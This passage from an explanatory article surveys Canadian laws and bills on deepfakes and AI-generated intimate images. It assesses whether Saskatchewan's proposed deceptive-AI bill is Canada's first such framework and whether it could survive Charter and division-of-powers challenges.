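Provinces have had laws on fake intimate images for longer than on election deepfakes. British Columbia's Intimate Images Protection Act, which covers AI-generated deepfakes, dates from 2023. The province amended it in 2025 and brought the changes into force by regulation in 2026, according to Courthouse Libraries BC's *Intimate Images Protection Statutes Amendment Act, 2025*. Prince Edward Island, New Brunswick, Manitoba and Quebec had also passed laws covering altered images by the end of 2024. This part of McLeod's bill isn't new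 to Saskatchewan either, since the province's Privacy Act has had similar rules since 2021.

Alberta was slower to cover AI fakes. Its 2017 law let victims sue for damages over shared intimate images and seek court orders against further sharing, the Regina radio station CJME reported. In March 2026, Technology Minister Nate Glubish said the government wanted to extend the right to sue to AI fakes and audio recordings (Lethbridge News Now's *Alberta to change legislation allowing lawsuits over sharing deepfake intimate images* (2026)).

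The government introduced those changes in Bill 33 on 27 October 2026. The Government of Alberta's *Scrapping DEI hiring practices* (2026), a news release named after the more contentious half of the bill, sets out the new rules. Victims can sue anyone who shares, or threatens to share, real or fake intimate content without their consent. They can withdraw consent they gave earlier. They can also take action against people whose negligence causes the content to spread, which would presumably include a man who leaves his former girlfriend's pictures in a shared folder.

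Bill 33 also makes it a provincial offence to share such content without consent, punishable by a fine of up to $10,000, up to two years in jail, or both. This could matter a lot for fake nudes of adults, because the Criminal Code's offence probably doesn't cover them. An Alberta victim could ask the police to act without waiting for Parliament to change the Code.

Simes wrote on 17 November that Alberta had already passed legislation on the use of AI to spread intimate images, but this seems to have been slightly early. Two days later, Calgary Dispatch's *Alberta Bill 33 draws criticism over public-sector hiring rules* (2026) reported that everything in the bill was still a proposal. The bill had passed by 3 December, according to the Government of Alberta's *Fall sitting concludes and delivers for Albertans* (2026), which doesn't say when the new rules take effect.

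Under Bill 33, a victim could gain a much stronger case against the person who shared a fake and still wait a long time for its removal. Two months before the bill's introduction, Marck pointed out that Alberta had no dedicated fast process for getting a protection order. The government's description of the bill mentions neither such a process nor a power to order platforms to remove images.

Nova Scotia's bill on AI-generated images, introduced on 10 September 2026, amends the province's Intimate Images and Cyber-protection Act. Fitzpatrick reported that, according to Justice Minister Scott Armstrong, victims would not have to prove the images were shared without their consent. This is sensible because it is hard to prove that you never agreed to something, while a person who got permission can usually point to a message or a conversation.

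Ontario tabled a bill on 16 November, the day before McLeod tabled his. Ontario's bill would give victims of intimate image abuse a new legal way to get the images deleted, according to The Canadian Press' *Ontario tables law to more quickly deal with intimate image abuse* (2026).

The harm these bills address appears to be growing, at least among young people. The Canadian Centre for Child Protection counted 527 cases of non-consensual sharing of intimate images involving Canadian youth in 2025, up from 436 in 2024, as Marck notes. Those figures are not limited to AI fakes, and some of the increase could be because people are more willing to report.

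### The federal bills on platforms

Two other federal bills about online content preceded Saskatchewan's. The first was Bill C-277, Michael Coteau's private member's bill on online deepfakes. Private member's bills seldom become law, so it is better evidence of political interest in Ottawa than of what the rules will be.

Bill C-34, the government's own online safety bill, is much more likely to pass. It followed on 10 June, near the end of a sitting in which the government also released a new AI strategy (The Canadian Press' *Here’s what you need to know about Ottawa’s new policies* (2026)). Most attention went to the bill's effect on children. It would create a new regulator and force social media platforms to block users under 16 (Karadeglija's *Ottawa moves to bar kids under 16 from social media, regulate chatbots* (2026)).

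C-34 would also require the companies behind AI chatbots to act responsibly, reduce the risk of harmful content and have a plan for conversations about suicide, self-harm or violence. Wyatt Tessari L'Allié, founder of the advocacy group Artificial Intelligence Governance and Safety Canada, called the bill an important first step but said its effectiveness depends on how the details are worked out (The Canadian Press' *Feds’ AI bill good ‘first step’* (2026)).

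The important parts of C-34 for deepfakes are its labelling rule for realistic synthetic content and its 24-hour deadline for removing intimate images, both of which would apply to platforms.

In August 2026, an Ontario minister called on Ottawa to go further and impose a federal ban. A national rule would help when a fake crosses provincial borders. If a man in Winnipeg makes a fake of a woman in Regina and posts it on a site that people read in Halifax, then under the present mix of laws her lawyer may first have to work out which province's rules apply.

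### How the laws compare

The table shows the main Canadian measures, including some that had not become law by early December 2026.

| Measure | Content covered | Who is protected | Who can act | Sanction | Satire |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saskatchewan's bill | Deceptive AI audio, images and video | Apparently anyone harmed | Victims; police | Compensation, destruction and removal | Allowed if not manipulative |
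| Manitoba's election law | Election disinformation and deepfakes | Candidates and voters | Election authorities | Up to $20,000 a day | Not reported |
| Alberta's Bill 23 | Realistic fakes likely to mislead voters | Provincial politicians and election officials | Election Commissioner; Chief Electoral Officer | Up to $10,000 for a person or $100,000 for an organization, per day if they disobey an order | No exemption |
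| Alberta's Bill 33 | Real, altered and AI-generated intimate images, video and audio | The person shown | Victims; prosecutors | Civil remedies; up to $10,000 and two years in jail | Not reported |
| Nova Scotia's bill | Intimate images, including those AI created or altered | The person shown | Victims | Damages and removal orders | Not reported |
| Federal Bill C-25 | Imitations meant to mislead | Federal political figures | Federal election authorities | Prosecution | A defence |
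| Federal Bill C-34 | Realistic synthetic content and intimate images on platforms | Platform users and people shown in intimate images | A new regulator | Not reported | Not reported |

The election laws mostly rely on public officials for enforcement, which makes sense because a lawsuit would seldom finish before the vote. The provincial intimate-image laws rely more on victims, who may want control over what happens to the pictures. As far as is known, Saskatchewan's bill relies on lawsuits for everything it covers, although McLeod's comment about the police suggests it may do more.

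The measures also differ in how much a judge must decide. In an intimate-image case, the main issues are whether the picture shows the victim and whether she consented. Alberta's election ban uses a fixed list of people. The Saskatchewan bill is much harder to draft because its definition of deception has to work for a phone scam, a furnace advertisement and a joke about the premier.

### What Saskatchewan would be the first to do

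If someone made a realistic video in which a Regina doctor recommends a worthless diet pill, neither the election laws nor the intimate-image laws would apply, because the doctor isn't a politician and the video isn't sexual. Older laws on fraud, consumer protection and privacy could help, but none of them was written for deepfakes. Under McLeod's bill, the creator would have to label the video, and both the doctor and a patient who bought the pills could apparently sue.

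No other Canadian measure in the table does that. The election laws protect public debate and the intimate-image laws protect the person shown, but Saskatchewan would also give a claim to the person who believed the fake. It would put a labelling duty on creators too, whatever their content is about. McLeod's claim is reasonable in this sense, as long as the bill's text is as broad as Simes describes.

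Bill C-34 is the strongest counterexample to the claim that Saskatchewan's framework is Canada's first. It came five months earlier and also covers realistic synthetic content on many subjects. McLeod can't dismiss it for being only a bill, because his own framework is only a bill too. The best defense of the claim is that C-34 regulates companies and, as reported, doesn't let someone who loses money to a deepfake sue its creator. That difference is real, but it makes Saskatchewan the first to take a particular approach to deceptive AI, which is a smaller achievement than having Canada's first framework.

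The claim would also look weaker if the bill left out elections, which the throne speech promised to cover. Manitoba and Alberta already protect their own provincial candidates. Without election provisions, Saskatchewan's law would cover a fake doctor selling pills, but the province might still have no specific protection for candidates for its own legislature.

Even on the narrower reading, Saskatchewan might not be first. McLeod's bill will probably not pass before the spring of 2027, which leaves other governments several months to pass a general law of their own. That could be enough time, since Alberta passed Bill 33 about five weeks after introducing it.

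## Could the law survive a constitutional challenge?

Someone sued under the bill could argue that it is invalid, either because it limits free expression too much or because only Parliament can pass such a law. An advocacy group might also challenge it before anyone is sued. A law confined to fakes that cause real harm would probably survive both arguments, but a general ban on misleading AI content, enforced with fines or jail, could fail on either.

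No Canadian court seems to have tested a deepfake law against the Charter, so older cases about lies, tobacco warnings and cyberbullying are the best guide.

### How the Charter test works

Section 2(b) of the Charter guarantees "freedom of thought, belief, opinion and expression". In *Irwin Toy v. Quebec* (1989), a case about advertising to children, the Supreme Court of Canada read this to cover almost anything that conveys a meaning, with violence as the main exception. A fake video of the premier conveys a meaning, so section 2(b) protects it even though the meaning is false.

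Section 1 of the Charter allows reasonable limits on freedom of expression that the government can justify in a free and democratic society, and *R. v. Oakes* (1986) set out the test judges use. First, the law's purpose must be pressing and substantial. Protecting people from fraud and sexual humiliation easily qualifies. Second, the law must be rationally connected to that purpose. The government needs a sensible reason to think the law will help, but not proof that it will. Third, the judge asks whether a law that restricted less speech would work about as well, a step called minimal impairment. Finally, the judge weighs the law's benefits against the damage to expression.

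Governments most often lose at the third step. The result also depends on the kind of speech, because courts protect political speech much more than lies told for money. The same clause could therefore be much easier to justify against a cryptocurrency scam than against a comedian.

### Two laws against falsehood that failed

In *R. v. Zundel* (1992), the Supreme Court voted four to three to strike down the Criminal Code offence of publishing news that the publisher knows is false and that is likely to injure "a public interest". Prosecutors had charged Ernst Zundel, a Toronto publisher, for distributing a pamphlet that denied the Holocaust. Justice Beverley McLachlin wrote for the majority that section 2(b) protects even deliberate lies, some of which have value. One of her examples was a doctor who exaggerates the spread of an epidemic to persuade people to get vaccinated.

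The offence then failed under section 1. It descended from an English statute of 1275 meant to protect the great men of the realm from damaging rumours. The majority refused to let the government give it a modern purpose that Parliament had never adopted. The phrase "a public interest" was also so broad that prosecutors could have used it against many unpopular claims.

Saskatchewan can avoid the first problem because its bill is new and the government has explained its purpose. The second is a real risk because one of the government's stated concerns, that deepfakes undermine trust, is about as vague as injury to a public interest. If the bill allows lawsuits or prosecutions over lost trust alone, a challenger will cite *Zundel*. Financial loss and damage to reputation would be much safer grounds for legal action.

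The other failed law banned certain false statements about candidates and other political figures during a federal election campaign, such as false claims about their citizenship or criminal record, if the speaker meant to affect the result. Parliament had removed the word "knowingly" from the rule in 2018, and a conviction could bring up to five years in prison. In *Canadian Constitution Foundation v. Canada* (2021), Ontario judge Breese Davies struck the rule down because it could punish people who honestly believed what they were repeating. Keeping "knowingly" would have been an obvious narrower option, and Parliament restored a knowledge requirement later that year.

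This ruling threatens McLeod's bill less than it might seem to, because the bill as reported applies to creators. People who share a deepfake often believe it, but its creator nearly always knows that the events never happened. Requiring proof that the creator knew the content was false would therefore take little protection away from victims. It would protect someone like a freelancer who clones a football player's voice after an agency assures her that he approved the script. She knows the voice is artificial but honestly believes the endorsement is real.

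Manitoba officials said a similar distinction in their election bill respects freedom of speech, Western Standard reported. Case law supports them. In *R. v. Lucas* (1998), the Supreme Court upheld the crime of publishing a defamatory libel that the publisher knows is false. Two protesters in Saskatoon had been charged with it over placards that made false accusations against a police officer.

### The ban on deception

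*Zundel* and the 2021 case both concerned crimes, and the province has more room to legislate when the only consequence is a civil action. In *Hill v. Church of Scientology of Toronto* (1995), the Supreme Court declined to require defamation plaintiffs to prove that the defendant knew a statement was false or was reckless about whether it was true. A law allowing civil claims over deepfakes could probably omit that requirement too, as long as victims have to show harm and honest speakers have defences.

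Defences are important to whether the law could survive a challenge. When McLeod introduced the Defamation Act, he said it "strikes a balance between freedom of expression and the protection of reputation", according to Law360 Canada. Much of that balance comes from defences such as fair comment, which exist alongside the new act's rules. The only protection news reports mention in the AI bill is for parody and satire.

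A court struck down an earlier provincial law, Nova Scotia's Cyber-safety Act, because it restricted too much speech. The province passed the act in 2013, after the death of a teenager, Rehtaeh Parsons, to let victims of cyberbullying sue and obtain protection orders. Cyberbullying included any electronic communication that someone ought reasonably to expect would harm another person's emotional well-being, self-esteem or reputation. The challenge, *Crouch v. Snell* (2015), arose from a dispute between two former business partners, one of whom had obtained an order against the other. Justice Glen McDougall accepted that the act's purpose was pressing but struck down the whole act, because its definition covered true statements and ones made without malice, and it gave the speaker no defence of truth.

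Nova Scotia's original cyberbullying law is probably the closest Canadian precedent, because it was also a provincial law that relied heavily on civil remedies and addressed a harm nobody disputes. Nova Scotia replaced it with a narrower act, which the province is now extending to AI-generated images. Saskatchewan's ban is in a better position because it concerns fabricated content. But "deceptive" could be read as broadly as "cyberbullying" was if the bill doesn't specify what kind of harm must result.

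The ban is easiest to defend when it applies to scams and fake nudes. In *Canada v. JTI-Macdonald* (2007), the Supreme Court upheld a ban on promoting tobacco in ways that were false, misleading or likely to create a wrong impression of its dangers, so a rule against fake investment advertisements should also survive. Fake nudes have little value as expression and do serious harm, and a judge can apply a rule based on consent without deciding what is true.

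### The labelling duty

Making people say something also limits expression, so the labelling duty needs its own justification. In *RJR-MacDonald v. Canada* (1995), the Supreme Court struck down a rule that made cigarette companies print health warnings without naming the government as their source, because the government hadn't shown that warnings with a named source would work less well. Parliament tried again with warnings attributed to Health Canada, and the court upheld them in *JTI-Macdonald*, even though they covered half of the package's main surfaces.

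A "made with AI" label is milder than either kind of warning because it is short and factual and doesn't force the creator to express an opinion. Its purpose is again to prevent deception, and the rational connection is fairly easy to show because experiments have found that labels reduce belief in false claims. A challenger would point to evidence that labels make unlabelled fakes more convincing, but the government doesn't need perfect evidence at this step.

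The duty could fail the minimal impairment test. If it applies to any AI content that looks authentic, it covers an estate agent's AI-generated living room furniture and a comedian's satire about a snow-shovel tax, as well as a fake endorsement. The government would have to explain why it didn't limit the duty to content that could cause harm, or let satirists put the label in the credits. The comedian has the strongest case, because the label could spoil her joke about the government. The estate agent's case is weaker, because courts readily accept disclosure rules for people who are selling something.

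A judge who found the labelling duty too broad wouldn't have to strike it down completely. In *R. v. Sharpe* (2001), the Supreme Court added two narrow exceptions to the law on child pornography and upheld the rest. A Saskatchewan court could similarly exempt satire from the duty, although judges are reluctant to rewrite a law when the legislature could fix the problem in several ways.

### Court-ordered removal

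Takedown orders are easier to defend if they come after a trial. By then a judge has found that a particular file is unlawful, and leaving it online would continue the harm. An order to delete that file restricts much less speech than an order to close the creator's account or ban them from posting about the victim.

An order before trial is riskier, because the judge might silence someone who later wins. In defamation cases, Canadian courts traditionally grant such orders only when the words are plainly defamatory and no defence could succeed. The bill could justifiably make them easier to get for fake nudes, because nothing is lost by keeping those offline until a trial. But a fake that comments on an election or a strike could become pointless if a court removed it for six months. *Crouch v. Snell* suggests that orders made without hearing from the other side are also risky, since McDougall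 objected to a process that excluded respondents even when there was no emergency.

*Equustek* offers less support here than the worldwide reach of its order suggests. The Supreme Court emphasized that the order required Google to de-index websites that were violating court orders, and did not see it as an order to remove speech that, on its face, engaged freedom of expression. The maker of a political video could argue that their case is different.

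### Does "good fun" protect a satirist?

McLeod assured reporters that AI content made "in good fun" would "continue to be used safely", as Simes reported.

A court would give this assurance little weight, because it has to apply the words of the act. The assurance also covers only satire made in "good fun", which is unlikely to lead to a lawsuit anyway. Satire aimed at powerful people needs protection more, because it is often meant to hurt. Canadian law does protect some very unkind comedy. In *Ward v. Quebec* (2021), the Supreme Court narrowly ruled for a comedian who had mocked a disabled young singer, although that case concerned Quebec's own human rights charter.

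The civil-liberties objection is that a satirist has to decide whether to publish before any judge has explained what "manipulative" means. A broadcaster with a legal department can get advice, but someone who makes videos at home may drop the idea, which lawyers call a chilling effect. Saskatchewan's lack of an anti-SLAPP law adds to the risk. The objection is good, but easy to meet. Besides protecting satire that a reasonable viewer would recognize, the bill could require proof, for anything else, that the creator meant people to believe it.

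### A joke about Kamala Harris

A deepfake law can lose in court over satire, as happened in California. In July 2024, Christopher Kohls posted a mock campaign advertisement, labelled as parody, in which an AI imitation of Vice President Harris's voice called her "the ultimate diversity hire". Governor Gavin Newsom denounced the video and signed two deepfake bills that September, and Kohls's lawyers sued within minutes, according to *Kohls v. Bonta*, a case history by the Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute, which represents him.

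California's AB 2839 let anyone who received a deceptive election deepfake sue its creator or a person who reposted it. The law covered content that would "falsely appear to a reasonable person to be an authentic record", which is close to the reported trigger for Saskatchewan's labelling duty. It allowed satire only with a disclaimer. Judge John Mendez of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California struck down the whole law in *Kohls v. Bonta* in August 2025.

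Mendez accepted that political deepfakes threaten elections and that California had a compelling interest in regulating them. But the state had to use the least restrictive means, and he listed several narrower options. It could have limited the law to lies about when and where to vote, for example, or let only candidates who were harmed sue. Defamation and privacy law already gave victims some recourse. The required disclaimer would have filled the screen on many videos, and he wrote that a mandatory label on satire "would kill the joke". He also found the law too vague.

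Saskatchewan's bill has some advantages over AB 2839. California's law penalized fakes that hurt a candidate but not flattering ones, which Mendez treated as viewpoint discrimination. Nothing in the reports suggests that Saskatchewan would do the same. Its right to sue also seems to be for victims, whereas AB 2839 would have let Californians sue over fakes they recognized immediately.

The legal tests differ even more. American courts presume that a law restricting speech because of its content is invalid, and such laws rarely survive. Canadian judges accept a law that falls within a range of reasonable options, even if they can imagine one that restricts speech slightly less. Mendez applied the same strict test to the compulsory disclaimer, while the Supreme Court of Canada has allowed mandatory warnings covering half of a cigarette package. His ruling is therefore a weak predictor of what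 a judge in Regina would decide, though it is useful for identifying the arguments that judge would hear.

California appealed on 19 September 2025, and the Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute lists no decision from the appeal court. The appeal seems to be mostly about the other law, AB 2655, which would have made large platforms remove or label election deepfakes that users reported. Alliance Defending Freedom, which represents a video platform and several satirists, argues in its *Answering Brief of Appellees Rumble Inc., Rumble Canada Inc., The Babylon Bee* (2026) that such a duty encourages platforms to delete too much. Mendez blocked AB 2655 because it conflicted with Section 230, the federal law that shields websites from liability for what their users post. Canada has no general equivalent, so that ruling would do little to help a platform in Saskatchewan.

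### Can a province pass this law?

Saskatchewan could use section 33 of the Charter, the notwithstanding clause, to keep the law in force for five years at a time even if it violates the right to free expression in section 2(b). The province used the clause in 2023 for a law on pupils' names and pronouns at school. There has been no report that it plans to do so for this bill. Even if it did, the clause can't give a province powers that belong to Parliament.

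The Constitution Act, 1867 divides lawmaking powers between Parliament and the provinces. Provinces make laws about "property and civil rights", which include contracts, consumer protection and most lawsuits between private people. Parliament makes criminal law. When someone argues that a law exceeds a government's powers, judges identify the law's main purpose and effect, which they call its "pith and substance", and decide which level of government has power over that subject.

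A right to sue for compensation is a typical provincial measure, and it doesn't matter much that the same act may also be a crime. In *Chatterjee v. Ontario* (2009), police found about $29,000 in a man's car, along with equipment that smelled of marijuana, but never charged him with an offence related to the money. The Supreme Court let Ontario take it under a civil law on the proceeds of crime. If a province can do that, it can surely let scam victims sue for compensation.

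Provinces can use fines and jail to enforce their own valid laws, as they do with securities and traffic rules, so penalties don't automatically turn a provincial law into criminal law. A fine for an advertiser who leaves off an AI label would probably count as this kind of enforcement.

A stand-alone offence of deceiving the public with AI would be much less secure. In *R. v. Morgentaler* (1993), the Supreme Court struck down a Nova Scotia law that banned abortions outside hospitals, with fines of at least $10,000. The province called it a health measure, but the court found from the legislature's debates that members were mainly trying to stop Dr. Henry Morgentaler from opening a clinic. It concluded that the ban was criminal law.

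Judges could read Saskatchewan's debates in the same way, and a challenger could already cite some of the government's statements. The throne speech promised an act "prohibiting" the misuse of AI voices and images, and Moe talked about criminal purposes. At second reading, McLeod would be wise to talk about compensation and consumers, and to leave punishment to Ottawa. If the bill contains an offence that goes too far, a court could strike it out and leave the right to sue in place, provided the two can stand separately.

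Regulating creators also improves the law's chances of surviving a challenge. Broadcasting and telecommunications are federal subjects, so a provincial law that regulated how phone companies screen calls would invite a challenge. In *Attorney General of Quebec v. Kellogg's* (1978), the Supreme Court allowed Quebec to stop a cereal company from using cartoons in television advertisements for children because the rule regulated the advertiser, not the broadcaster. Orders that reach foreign platforms also raise the issue of whether a province's power extends beyond its borders, which X has already argued in British Columbia.

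Overlap with federal law shouldn't be a serious problem. A federal law prevails over a provincial one only when the two conflict, and a stricter provincial rule usually doesn't count as a conflict. In 2005, Saskatchewan won a case on this point against the tobacco company Rothmans, Benson & Hedges, which had challenged the province's ban on displaying cigarettes where children could see them. Federal law allowed shops to display cigarettes, but a shopkeeper could obey both laws by keeping them out of sight. Similarly, a creator could label a video under Saskatchewan's law and a platform could label it again under Ottawa's.
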